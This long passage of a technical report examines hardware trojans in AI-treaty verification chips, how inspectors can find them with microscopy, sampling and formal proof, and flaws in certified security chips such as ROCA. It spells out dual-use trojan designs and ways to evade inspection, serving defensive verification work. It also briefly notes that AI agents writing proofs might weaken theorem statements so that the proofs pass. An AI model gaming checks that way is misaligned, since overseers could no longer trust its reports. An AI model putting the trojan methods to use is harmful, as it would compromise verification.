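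Huang publishes the RTL for every part of the Baochip-1x that computes on data. The parts that remain closed include the internal bus, the USB connection and the analog circuits. They should only pass data or power along, but Huang admits that nobody can rule out a backdoor in them. To save money, Huang added an open processor to a chip that another company, Crossbar, was already making, so the silicon also contains Crossbar's proprietary ARM processor, which the Baochip-1x does not use. Two governments would probably want to remove it, since an unused processor is a convenient place to hide a backdoor.

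Huang's *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunnie studios, 2026) works out how much memory an attacker could hide on this chip. Without an inspection, the attacker could add several kilobytes that respond only to a secret sequence of commands and don't noticeably change the chip's size or power use. Infrared images reveal any extra block of memory, because even the smallest block is far larger than the camera's resolution and needs its own supporting circuits. They also show the columns within a block, so an inspector would notice if a block had been widened.

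Single memory rows are too small to see. Huang thinks that an attacker who can modify the factory's own memory designs might add one extra row, and that an infrared scan of a 22-nanometre chip would probably reveal it. An undetected row could hide at most a few dozen bytes, but an encryption key needs only 32, so the gap matters for a device that signs records. The attacker would still need somewhere to put the logic that uses the key, and inspectors could examine any suspicious block with an electron microscope.

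The images in that analysis came from a commercial laser microscope, and Huang says home-built equipment shows many of the same details, but less clearly. Huang expects fully open chips to need more than a decade to compete on price. Foundries have published the full details of their processes at 130 and 180 nanometres but not at 22, so two governments can currently publish more of what they are inspecting if they use an older node.

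### What an older node costs

An older node makes a chip slower and less efficient. Huang expects careful designs at 22 or 28 nanometres to reach clock speeds of a gigahertz or more, which is enough to encrypt data in bulk. A design at 130 nanometres would usually run at a fraction of that speed. The 22 and 28 nanometre nodes also offer the most transistors for the money.

The energy that a circuit uses each time it switches is roughly proportional to *C* × *V*², where *C* is its capacitance and *V* the supply voltage. Capacitance shrinks roughly in line with feature size, and typical supply voltages are about 1.2 volts at 130 nanometres and 0.9 at 28. Each switch at the older node therefore uses about

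(130 ÷ 28) × (1.2 ÷ 0.9)² ≈ 8

times as much energy. A small module can probably afford this, because it sits beside accelerators that each draw hundreds of watts.

Speed is a harder constraint. To handle the 320 gigabits a second that Cankaya and colleagues expect at their gateway, a chip running at 1 GHz would have to hash 320 bits in every clock cycle, and one running at 100 MHz would have to hash 3,200. The slower chip would need about ten times as many hashing circuits. Since the pixel count scales with the number of transistors, inspectors would have about ten times as much hashing logic to photograph. At this traffic level, a faster 28-nanometre chip could therefore take less work to inspect than a slower 130-nanometre one, even though each cell is harder to identify.

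## Trojans small enough to escape inspection

An inspector has to check every transistor on a chip, even though an attacker may need to change only a few. Dorschel and colleagues, who found that some standard cells look alike under the microscope, also tested how few changes an attack needs. They laid out Ibex, a small open-source processor core, at 65 and 28 nanometres. Swapping three cells at 65 nanometres, or two at 28, made the processor's privilege check always pass, so any program could read keys and firmware in protected memory. The swaps needed no new wires, and the new cells matched the old ones in the available images.

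Dorschel and colleagues did not manufacture these chips. Testers would also notice this trojan as soon as a program reached protected memory without permission, and hiding it better would take a trigger and many more cell swaps. But the attackers in this study could only swap cells from the foundry's own library. Dorschel and colleagues see no practical defence against a foundry with unrestricted control of the silicon, and a treaty verifier may face such a foundry if the prover's government controls it.

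How much a smaller chip helps the inspector depends on what the attacker changes.

### Changing only the dopants

Foundries add impurity atoms, called dopants, to silicon to make the different regions of a transistor. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) describes a trojan made by putting the wrong dopant into parts of existing transistors, so that a gate always outputs 0 or always outputs 1. The trojan adds no transistors or wires, so photographs of the wiring match the layout.

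"Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans" (2013) describes a trojan made by changing only the doping of existing transistors. It was tested on a design derived from the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator holds 256 bits of secret internal state and produces each 128-bit number by encrypting one half of the state with the other half as the key. The trojan fixes all but *n* of the 256 bits at values the attacker knows. With *n* = 32, the attacker has to try at most about 4.3 billion possibilities, which takes about four seconds at a billion guesses a second. Without the trojan, trying every possible 128-bit number at that rate would take about 10^22 years.

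The output still looks random, because good encryption hides patterns in its input. With *n* = 32, it passed the random-number tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It would also pass the generator's start-up self-test, which compares a 32-bit checksum, short enough for an attacker to find frozen values that produce the right answer. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* addresses this weakness.

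Becker and colleagues also changed two gates in an encryption circuit designed to conceal its power use. The circuit still gave correct results, but the altered gates used nearly twice as much power for certain inputs. An attacker who knew this could recover the secret key from power measurements, while the other common power attacks the researchers tried worked no better than before. Under a treaty, the prover would be well placed to use such a trojan because it owns the building and supplies the module's electricity.

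Both results come from simulations. When Becker and colleagues wrote, nobody had reported a hardware trojan outside research.

### Photographing the dopants

Becker and colleagues assumed that inspectors could not reliably tell dopants apart in a large chip. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, tested that assumption on a 180-nanometre chip in which dopants alone set the function of some circuits. They polished the chip down to the contacts, the small metal plugs that touch the transistors, and scanned it with an electron microscope.

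The microscope's beam knocks electrons out of the chip. A contact looks bright if the silicon below it can easily replace those electrons and dark if it cannot. Failure analysts call this passive voltage contrast. The supply of electrons depends on the dopant and the silicon around it, so the four possible combinations appeared in four different shades.

Telling all four combinations apart took four times the usual magnification, and so up to 16 times as many images. At the lower magnification, one combination looked white and the other three black, which would be enough to expose some changes. *Reversing stealthy dopant-level circuits*, the 2015 journal version, estimates that an encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates needs 77 images at the lower magnification. The same circuit would need about 1,230 at the higher one. At that rate, a chip with 100,000 gates of logic would need about 8,300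 images. The H100, with 80 billion transistors at four per gate, would need about 1.7 billion.

Two governments could therefore afford to check the dopants of a small chip but not those of an accelerator. A wrong dopant is no easier to recognise on a smaller chip, though, and a fast tap would use a much newer process than 180 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues expect uniform, dopant-sensitive images of a whole chip to be costly and difficult to get. The equipment is improving. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026) describes a machine that both mills and images the sample, which avoids the surface contamination caused by moving it through air between two machines.

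### One gate among a hundred thousand

In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) put a trojan into a real chip, a version of the open-source OR1200 processor. They added an analog circuit the size of one or two ordinary cells to empty space in its 65-nanometre layout. The circuit collects a little charge whenever a certain wire switches. If a program switches that wire often enough, the charge flips the bit that decides whether the program has full control of the processor. The attack worked in all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and five ordinary programs never set it off.

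The smaller version of the added circuit measures about 6.4 by 2 microns on a chip of 2.1 mm², or about six millionths of the area. A digital circuit for the same job took 91 cells. Yang and colleagues estimate that the smaller version uses at most half a microwatt, while the processor's measured power varied by up to three microwatts either way, so inspectors who compare a suspect chip's power use with that of a known-good chip would probably miss it. According to Becker and colleagues, such comparisons can detect trojans only down to three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the design, or 10 to 100 gates on a chip of 100,000 gates.

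Yang and colleagues thought that a microscope would not help either, because the added gate looks almost the same as the others. Later evidence weakens this argument when inspectors have a trusted layout, since the blue team in the German experiment found all 16 added cells. Images of the metal layers could also show the wires that connect the A2 circuit to its targets. Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of finding the circuit in a small chip, although the German red team planted only digital cells.

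Yang and colleagues also expect this kind of trojan to be easier to build and harder to detect in a large processor such as Intel's, which has many more wires the trojan could connect to. Their experiment is good evidence for keeping a verification chip small.

One defence is to fill all the empty space on the chip with working circuits that a tester can check. Yang and colleagues object that this requires testing every filler circuit completely, and that it leaves less room for wiring, which slows the chip or makes it impossible to route. A small module that does not have to be fast could tolerate these drawbacks more easily than a commercial processor. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) proposes putting the detector on the chip. However, a detector adds to the TCB, and Becker and colleagues point out that a foundry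 can tamper with detection circuits too. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) looks for dormant trojans from outside the chip, using a laser to image the logic states of its circuits.

Attackers can also modify the analog parts a device already has. *SenTrojan* (2026) describes sensor trojans that need only slight changes to parts such as amplifiers, with no separate trigger circuit. A verification module would contain similar parts in its optical receiver and tamper sensors.

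### Which trojans a smaller chip exposes

| Change | How inspectors could find it | What a smaller chip adds |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gates or memory | Compare the lowest layer with the layout | Much less to photograph, and less empty space |
| Changed wiring | Compare the metal layers with the layout | Fewer wires and usually fewer layers |
| Look-alike cells | Keep those cells out of the design | Little, because the rule works at any size |
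| Wrong dopants | Photograph the contacts at high magnification | Lower cost, but no clearer image |
| Altered analog parts | Measure how the part behaves | Little |
| Altered manufacturing process | Destroy and measure many chips | Little |

Altering the manufacturing process leaves no particular spot for an inspector to find. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* lists thinner wires, weaker transistors and exposure to radiation as ways to make a chip fail under heavy use. A foundry can also change its settings so that a whole batch wears out early. According to Yang and colleagues, a defender would have to destroy and measure many chips to work out the foundry's settings.

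A change of this kind could make taps break down, but it would be a poor way to make them issue plausible false fingerprints. It could still be useful to a prover, who could present the breakdowns as ordinary wear.

### Why a security chip can be the easier target

Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off for the attacker. A dopant trojan is hard to see but also hard to give a trigger, so it tends to cause errors that ordinary testing finds. A trojan with a trigger can stay hidden during tests, but it adds parts that an inspector might see.

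Becker and colleagues' two trojans avoid this trade-off because they attack functions whose outputs don't reveal the tampering. A tester cannot tell a predictable random number from an unpredictable one by looking at it, and a circuit that leaks its key through its power use still gives correct answers. Fingerprints are much safer in this respect, because anyone with the same traffic can recompute them and compare.

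A security chip concentrates the functions that are hardest to check. Suppose a tap signs its fingerprints with a key from its own random-number generator. If only 32 bits of that key are unpredictable, the prover can work out the key and sign any fingerprint without altering the hashing circuit. In an accelerator, a gate with a fixed output would more often spoil a calculation without helping the attacker. A small security chip therefore has fewer places to hide a change, but a change there can be much more useful to an attacker.

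If two governments publish the chip's design and tests so that both can inspect it, they also make an attack easier. Becker and colleagues thought an attacker's main practical obstacle was probably working out the design and learning how the manufacturer would test it, and publication would remove much of that obstacle.

Designers can limit the damage a trojan does by making the module depend less on its own secrets. The verifier could generate the signing key on its own equipment and load it into the tap, although a power leak could still expose the key. If the module needs random numbers, it could combine the outputs of several independent generators from different makers, bit by bit, as in the coin-flip protocol. The result is unpredictable as long as one generator is sound.

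### What 300 clean chips can show

Because delayering destroys a chip, inspectors have to draw conclusions about the deployed chips from a sample. If a share *p* of the chips carries a trojan and inspectors pick *n* chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one altered chip is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, *P* is about 95%. If all 300 chips are clean, the inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the supply is altered. In a supply of 10,000 chips, about 100 could still be altered.

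A single altered chip is much harder to catch. If one chip in 10,000 carries a trojan, the chance that it is among the 300 is

300 ÷ 10,000 = 3%

To raise that chance to 95%, the inspectors would have to destroy 9,500 of the 10,000 chips.

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they open. If dust or poor images make them miss half of the altered chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip in 300 samples when 1% are altered falls to about 78%, and they need about 600 samples to get back to 95%. More samples do not help if the inspection method cannot detect the trojan at all, as can happen with a look-alike cell or a wrong dopant.

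The odds of detection also depend on when the attacker acts. A visible change to the layout or a mask appears in every chip, so inspecting one sample is enough to find it. To alter only a few chips, the attacker has to use a separate set of masks, or edit or replace finished chips.

Harack and colleagues distinguish attacks that need many altered devices from attacks that need only one, which can help designers decide where to rely on sampling. Suppose an agreement uses 10,000 taps, and a forbidden training job would send traffic past 200 of them. All 200 would have to forge their records, and 300 random samples would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. A gateway at the edge of the data centre carries the outgoing traffic through only a few devices, and corrupting one of them might be enough, so sampling gives it little protection against forgery.

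### Swapping chips after the inspection

An attacker can also use die substitution after inspection, replacing the silicon inside a package, or the whole packaged chip, with an altered copy. Becker and colleagues list replacing a chip with a copy during assembly or shipping among the ways to introduce a trojan, and this can happen even if a trusted factory made the originals. Fake chips do enter ordinary supply chains. In 2010, US authorities charged the chip broker VisionTech with selling counterfeits, many of them meant for systems such as high-speed train brakes, fighter jets and missile controls. The case concerned counterfeits rather than trojans, but a chip containing a trojan could enter a supply chain the same way.

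The first defence is sealed custody. Inspectors from both sides would seal the chips as they leave the factory and guard them until installation. Custody should begin with the design files, because one person with access to them could swap cells, as Dorschel and colleagues note. They recommend strict access controls and a way for the foundry to authenticate the files it receives.

Inspectors also need to know that a device is the one they sealed. Harack and colleagues suggest that a registry of AI chips could identify each one by a pattern of adhesive glitter and a photograph, and a module could carry the same kind of mark. After installation, the verifier could send the device a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, which it could answer only with the original key. If someone removed the device for longer than that, it would miss a challenge. This works only if nobody else has the key,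 so a weak random-number generator would defeat it. Infrared photographs of the deployed modules would also catch cruder swaps.

A second defence is to assign the units at random, as late as possible. If inspectors pick their samples at the factory, an attacker can swap in an altered unit during shipping. The two governments could instead deliver all the sealed units first, then use a joint coin flip to decide which ones to open and destroy and where to install the rest. Suppose they deliver 1,300 units, destroy 300 and install 1,000, and one unit has been altered. The inspectors have a 23% chance of opening it, and the chance that it ends up in one particular position is 1 in 1,300. If the attacker can use it in any position, however, the chance of success is 77%.

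A third defence is to put modules from different makers on the same cable and compare their fingerprints, much as Cankaya suggests for taps. Yang and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which trusted circuits monitor untrusted ones as they run. Comparing fingerprints works against dopant, analog and process trojans because it exposes a wrong result whatever the cause.

Adding modules makes forgery harder but creates more ways for the prover's secrets to leak. Suppose each of two modules independently has a 1% chance of carrying a trojan that could either forge records or leak data. A successful forgery would require both to be corrupt, which has a 0.01% chance, but the chance that at least one can leak is about 2%. The verifier would therefore want more modules, while the prover would have reason to refuse them unless it could check everything that each one sends out, as Cankaya's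 splitters and re-timers are meant to allow.

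## What formal verification of a small chip's design can prove

Formal verification can expose a trojan written into the RTL, which microscopy and ordinary testing are unlikely to do, because it proves a claim about the design for every input, including those no tester would think to try. It requires a written specification, a mathematical model of the circuit, and a proof.

### A counter that must not skip or repeat

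Suppose a network tap numbers its fingerprints so that the verifier will notice if one is missing, and a small counter in the chip supplies the numbers. Lyu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rtl2lean*, use a counter like this to show how software can translate RTL into a mathematical function. On each clock cycle, the function takes the current count and two input signals, reset and enable, and gives the next count:

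- 0, if reset is on
- count + 1, if reset is off and enable is on
- count, if both are off

The designers might claim that the counter never skips a number, meaning that each new value is 0, the old value, or the old value plus one. The three cases cover every possible input, and the claim holds in each case whatever the previous count was, so it holds after any number of cycles.

Suppose an attacker adds a line to the RTL that stops the counter whenever a certain 128-bit pattern appears in the traffic, even if enable is on. The tap would then give two fingerprints the same number and could pass one off as the other. The proof still succeeds, because a stopped counter never skips. The proof fails for the stricter claim that the count rises by exactly one whenever reset is off and enable is on, and the software can report the pattern that breaks this claim. A proof exposes a trojan in the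 RTL only if the specification covers the behaviour that the trojan changes.

For a circuit this small, the proof takes a few lines. Larger circuits need one of two methods. One is model checking, an automatic search for a reachable state that breaks the claim. An 8-bit counter has 256 states, but each extra bit of storage doubles the number, and a chip with 10 kilobytes of working memory has about 2^80,000. Model checkers use formulas to describe whole sets of states at once, but the computation needed still grows steeply with the size of the design. Engineers can limit the search to the first few thousand cycles, but a trojan could stay inactive for a billion cycles, which is only ten seconds at 100 MHz.

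One way around the limit is *k*-induction, which shows that if the claim has held for the last *k* cycles, it also holds in the next one. This covers runs of any length. The proof often fails at first because the software also checks states that the circuit never enters. Engineers then have to supply invariants, facts that are true in every reachable state, to exclude those states.

The other method uses a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly called Coq). People write a general mathematical proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *Kami* (Choi, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, 2017) used Coq to verify an infinite family of multicore processors with shared memory. The processors run the basic part of RISC-V, an open instruction set (the list of instructions a processor must carry out). A model checker could not do this, because it works on one finite circuit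 at a time. Proofs of this kind used to take experts months or years.

### Proving that a device keeps its key

Formal verification can also show that a key never reaches an output. Engineers compare two copies of the circuit that hold different keys and receive the same inputs. If the outputs match on every cycle, the outputs reveal nothing about the key. But a tap that signs its fingerprints must produce outputs that depend on its key, so even a tap without a trojan would fail this test.

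*Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) gives a security definition that an honest tap could meet. The definition is built into Knox, a framework for verifying hardware security modules, which are single-purpose devices that hold a secret and perform a few operations with it. It uses an imaginary stand-in that does not have the secret and can only request the operations in the specification, such as signing a message. If the stand-in can reproduce every signal on the device's wires, on every cycle and for any input, then an attacker at those wires learns only what the permitted operations reveal. The stand-in must also match the timing of the signals, so a device whose response time depends on its key would fail.

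One of the Knox devices returns a stored secret to anyone who enters the right PIN, and locks after ten wrong guesses. An early version gave correct answers and kept its data intact through power cuts, but its processor took slightly longer to record a wrong guess than to clear the record after a right one. An attacker could try every possible PIN by cutting the power after each guess, when there had been enough time to clear the record but not to record a wrong guess. The team found the flaw because the proof failed on this version.

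Another Knox device hashes passwords with a dedicated SHA-256 circuit, the kind a tap would need for its fingerprints. It takes about 300 lines of Verilog, a language for writing RTL. Verification showed that the circuit could receive an unintended command just after start-up if an uninitialised wire held a particular value, an error that tests would rarely trigger.

Knox cannot handle public-key signatures because the gap between their mathematical definition and fast code is too wide for its solver. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor called Parfait. Parfait divides the gap into five levels, from the specification through C and assembly code to the circuit, and proves that each level leaks no more than the one above it. Two of its devices run on the Ibex processor core.

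| Device | Verilog (lines) | Software (lines) | Specification (lines) | Proof (lines) | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knox, secret behind a PIN | 2,670 | 190 | 32 | 470 | 16 hours |
| Knox, password hasher | 3,020 | 240 | 5 | 650 | 4 hours |
| Knox, one-time login codes | 2,950 | 360 | 10 | 830 | 2.5 hours |
| Parfait, password hasher on Ibex | 13,500 | 1,000 | 30 | 510 | 6 minutes |
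| Parfait, signer on Ibex | 13,500 | 2,300 | 40 | 810 | 80 hours |

The specification line counts exclude the definitions of standard algorithms such as SHA-256. Checking time depends heavily on how much the device computes. Parfait's signer and password hasher use the same processor design, but the signer runs for tens of millions of cycles and the hasher for hundreds of thousands. Moving the devices to a different processor took two hours of work and ten new lines of proof.

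These results suit rival states well, because a proof makes it much less important who wrote the code. To accept Parfait's signer, the two sides would have to agree on the 40-line specification, about 100 lines describing how an honest computer talks to the device, and the published definitions of the algorithms, but they would not have to read the 15,800 lines of Verilog and software. If one side had hidden a command in that code to release the key, no stand-in could reproduce the output, and the proof would fail. Both sides would still have to trust the proof tools and two compilers, but each could run its own copies.

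Parfait's signer also needs no random-number generator. Its owner loads the keys from outside, and the device derives the one-time number in each signature from a secret key and a counter. The dopant trojan that Becker and colleagues put into a random-number generator would therefore have nothing to attack. Zhao (2024) extends Knox's definition to modules with true random-number generators, but a proof about RTL has to assume that the physical source is random, and Becker's trojan breaks that assumption.

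The proof holds for one program on one processor, and the team had to replace Ibex's multiplier with a simpler one. It does not cover leaks through power use or electromagnetic radiation. The signer makes 1.1 signatures a second, compared with about 13 for two commercial devices, mostly because the verified compiler produces slower code. That speed could be enough for a tap if it combined many fingerprints under each signature.

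### Ibex and OpenTitan

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer than Parfait to proving that Ibex runs every program correctly. CHERIoT-Ibex is a version of Ibex by Microsoft that attaches limits to every memory address a program holds. Ploix and colleagues wrote software to translate the official description of the instruction set into a form that a commercial model checker could use. They then proved that the processor always exchanges the same data with its memory as the description requires.

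Ploix and colleagues found about 30 bugs, four of which broke the rule that a program can never widen its own access. In one of the four, the check on a memory access subtracted the width of the access from the upper limit. If the limit was 0 and the width 4, the 32-bit subtraction wrapped around to 4,294,967,292, and the program could reach memory far outside its range. They expect that heavy testing would have caught some of the bugs, since the design was still young.

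The same method found a bug in the memory protection of ordinary Ibex, which had already been extensively tested. After one kind of instruction changed the protection settings, the processor checked the next instruction against the old settings. Ploix and colleagues do not consider this a significant vulnerability, but it shows that a bug can survive thorough testing of a small core. Chips that had only testing and certification have had more serious flaws.

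Ibex is also the processor in OpenTitan, the open-source root of trust, which is the component a device's other security functions depend on. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports that Nuvoton now makes the chip for Chromebooks and that Google was preparing to use it in its data centres. The quality claims for the complete chip are based on testing, with more than 90% coverage of its code and functions and over 40,000 tests every night. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes an examination of the manufactured chip that assumed a strong attacker and led to several hardening measures. OpenTitan shows that an open security chip can reach production, but it does not yet have a proof of the complete chip that two governments could adopt.

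### What the proof leaves out

Ploix and colleagues report that their proof leaves out the multiplication and division instructions and assumes that nobody enters debug mode, because the official description does not cover that mode. Someone designing a trojan would look for gaps like these. If a secret pattern switched the processor into debug mode and released the contents of memory, the proof would still be valid, because it does not apply to that mode. Two governments could remove such features from the module or write a specification for them.

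Formal verification can also miss leaks that the specification doesn't cover. Ploix and colleagues compare outputs but not their timing, and another group found that CHERIoT-Ibex could leak a little information about protected memory through timing. Knox and Parfait cover timing, but only down to the clock cycle.

A processor can match its specification exactly and still be wrong if the specification contains an error that nobody has noticed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, found a bug in the official RISC-V description while verifying an operating system.

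Many security flaws are hard to recognise without knowing what the designers intended. *Mjolnir* (2026) examined 34 known security bugs in the core firmware of Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. Fifteen were faults such as a missing permission check or a badly verified signature. One let unprivileged callers issue certain commands, which is a bug only because the project's rules reserve those commands for privileged callers. A proof can catch this bug only if someone has written that rule down.

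A backdoor written openly into the specification would also pass verification, because a proof shows only that the design meets the specification. A 40-line specification is short enough for both sides to argue over each line, but the definitions it uses need the same scrutiny.

The verifier also relies on assumptions about the mathematics of the algorithms. A proof can show that a tap computes SHA-256 correctly, but the verifier also needs it to be practically impossible to find two different sets of traffic with the same hash. This is widely believed to be true of SHA-256, but the chip's proof does not establish it.

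### From RTL to the layout

The factory receives a layout, so each translation after the RTL needs its own check. Engineers usually check the first translation, from RTL to netlist, with equivalence checking. Software connects both versions to the same inputs and uses a solver to search for any input that makes their outputs differ. It normally pairs each register in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist and compares only the logic between registers. Since it does not have to follow the circuit from cycle to cycle, it works on much larger designs than model checking does.

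This also helps when chip design programs produce a different netlist each time. The two governments need only show that whichever netlist they use behaves like the RTL, and each can run its own checker. A trojan added to the logic by a compromised program would then have to get past both checkers.

Equivalence checking compares only logical behaviour. If a circuit affects no output but its power draw varies with the key, the netlist with that circuit is logically equivalent to the one without it. The netlist also stays logically equivalent if a program removes a duplicated security check, even though designers include the duplicate so that an attacker who disturbs the chip has to succeed twice.

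A chip submitted for manufacture in August 2026 shows roughly how far proof now reaches. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how AI agents designed the chip and its software under one person's direction. The Lean kernel checked the first link, from the specification to some of the circuit descriptions. The later links, from those descriptions to the Verilog and then to the netlist, rely on a solver's equivalence checks, whose results the kernel does not check. In August 2026, Hickey found no public general-purpose tool for importing Verilog into Lean. *Rtl2lean* can translate only some designs, and readers must also trust its translator because the proof applies to the translated model.

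The proofs also cover only part of the chip. In the version Hickey measured, 288 of the 902 flip-flops came from circuits that Lean had checked. The rest, including those in the processor core, came from RTL that AI agents had written directly.

Later steps add cells that appear nowhere in the RTL. The final layout contains 43,884 cells, of which 11,212 are logic. About a quarter of the logic cells are buffers and similar parts the design programs inserted to fix timing, distribute the clock or strengthen signals. The 32,672 non-logic cells fill gaps or support the power supply. Another program can extract a netlist from the finished layout and compare it with the approved one. This comparison would reveal a working circuit hidden among the fillers, but both sides would have to trust that program too.

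None of these checks can detect a change made at the foundry. Ploix and colleagues' proof covers the memory protection in Ibex. It would still hold if a foundry made the cell swaps that Dorschel and colleagues used to disable that protection, and only inspecting the silicon could reveal those swaps.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the labour of writing proofs limited formal verification to a few small designs. Ploix and colleagues, for example, found nearly all their invariants by hand, studying failed proofs. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes systems in which a language model proposes invariants and a conventional checker tests them. When the checker finds a counterexample, the model uses it to propose new invariants. This approach has worked on several RISC-V processors.

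*Rtl2lean* uses a similar loop with Lean. It produced 403 theorems about six small designs, including a keyboard controller and a data buffer, and Lean accepted all of them. *CktFormalizer* (2026) avoids translating RTL by having the AI write the circuit directly in Lean, whose kernel also checks the proof that the circuit meets its specification.

Rival states can use AI to write these proofs without trusting it, because the kernel rejects any invalid step and either government can check the finished proof on its own computers. A hostile or careless AI could still do harm by changing what the theorem claims. Hickey therefore forbade the AI agents from weakening a statement to prove it, and reserved human attention for the statements.

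*Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (Lee and Kang, 2026) verifies a processor that can have any number of cores and carries out instructions as soon as their inputs are ready, instead of in the order written. Most fast processors work this way, and Parfait's designers had said two years earlier that covering them would take new ideas. Lee and Kang designed the processor and the main specifications, and AI agents wrote most of the proofs. The proof leaves out caches and some of the features that make commercial processors fast, and it does not address timing leaks. Its guarantee is therefore weaker than Parfait's, but it covers a much more complex machine.

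The agents also worked on the specifications. One found that an intermediate specification allowed behaviour it should have forbidden, and proposed the right correction. Another wrongly modelled when a certain kind of write becomes visible to other cores, and Lee and Kang had to correct the mistake.

The clearest measure of the labour involved comes from Kaashoek and Zeldovich, who used AI agents to verify a complete small operating system of 6,657 lines in 102 days. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or about 240 for each line of the system, but nobody has to read them. It uncovered 11 bugs in the system. The firmware of a verification module would probably be much shorter than an operating system. But a proof of this kind assumes that the processor behaves as specified, so it would have to be combined with a proof about the hardware.

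AI can also help write the specification. In *ATLAS* (2026), GPT-5 reads the documentation of three designs with known bugs and writes security properties, which a commercial tool then tests. This may catch rules that people forgot to write down, but it cannot determine whether the rules are the ones two governments want.

Proof effort may therefore stop being the main reason to keep a verification module small. For example, the twelve hashing circuits in Cankaya and colleagues' gateway are copies of one block of code, so a single proof covers them all, and only the logic that divides traffic among them needs a further proof. An inspector with a microscope would still have to photograph every copy. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a plan for protecting AI models from state attackers, uses formal methods for its high-assurance components and still calls for minimal, purpose-built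 features. For a module that rivals must inspect, the main limits on size are now the microscope work and the length of specification that both sides can fully understand.

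## Vulnerabilities found in small certified security chips

Small, single-purpose security chips have been in everyday use for decades. Smart cards hold the keys in bank cards and passports. Security keys, such as Yubico's YubiKey, sign a challenge to prove who is logging in. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a chip, or sometimes firmware inside a larger chip, that stores a computer's keys and signs reports on which software the computer started. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes the makers of these devices as following a "simpler-is-safer" rule, on the grounds that simple hardware, software and protocols leave less to attack and less to audit. The security record of these chips is therefore evidence on whether being small is enough to make a device secure.

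### What a certificate covers

Makers of these chips usually seek certificates under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. The maker writes a document that lists the product's security functions and specifies which parts will be examined. An accredited laboratory checks the product against that document, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. Seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, set how much evidence the maker must supply, and a plus sign marks extra requirements. Vulnerability testing has its own scale from 1 to 5. An evaluation takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

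FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules, is narrower. Laboratories check that a module implements approved algorithms correctly, handles keys properly, tests itself and has the physical protection required for its security level.

Patel (2026), who used to evaluate network products for a US laboratory, stresses in *SoK* how little a Common Criteria certificate guarantees. It covers one version of a product in one configuration, and only the functions inside the boundary that the maker drew. For many products, the vulnerability analysis consists of searching for publicly known flaws and testing whether they apply, assuming an attacker with limited time and standard equipment. Smart card chips face much tougher testing, but at every level the standard can prescribe only a process, and no step in it guarantees finding a flaw that nobody has described before. The maker also chooses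 and pays the laboratory, so the laboratory has little commercial reason to investigate further than it must.

The higher certification levels require some formal verification of the specification, but not of the implementation (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023, *sec-certs*). All the certified chips described below failed in their implementation.

### Keys with too little randomness

RSA, a common method of signing and encrypting, starts from two large random primes. They form the private key, and their product forms the public key. Finding primes by testing random numbers is slow on a small chip, so a library for Infineon's security chips built them with a formula. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked it out from the keys alone, without seeing any code:

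*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

*M* is a fixed number, so only *k* and *a* vary from one prime to the next. In a 512-bit RSA key, each prime is 256 bits long, but *k* has 37 bits and *a* has 62, so the prime has only 99 bits of randomness. Longer keys had the same weakness. Anyone who knew a 2048-bit public key, a very common size, could calculate the private key for at most about $40,000 of rented computing, without touching the chip.

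The ROCA flaw dates from 2012 at the latest and became public in October 2017. The affected chips held FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria EAL5+ certificates. Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. They found weak keys on 55% of the Estonian identity cards they sampled and in the TPMs of 10 out of 41 laptop models. The faulty code was often in read-only memory, so nobody could fix it in devices already sold.

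Notifying the users also went badly. The researchers told Infineon in February 2017. In June, an Austrian health provider warned European Union governments, but the warning named only two products and the company that had assembled them. According to Janovsky and colleagues, Estonia's government did not learn until early September that its cards were affected, shortly before an election with online voting. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports that Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November and began issuing new certificates for them.

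### Signatures that leak the key

Signatures based on elliptic curves, a newer alternative to RSA, need a fresh secret number for each signature. An attacker who learns even a few bits of that number for enough signatures can calculate the signing key. The standard defence is code that takes the same time whatever the secret is.

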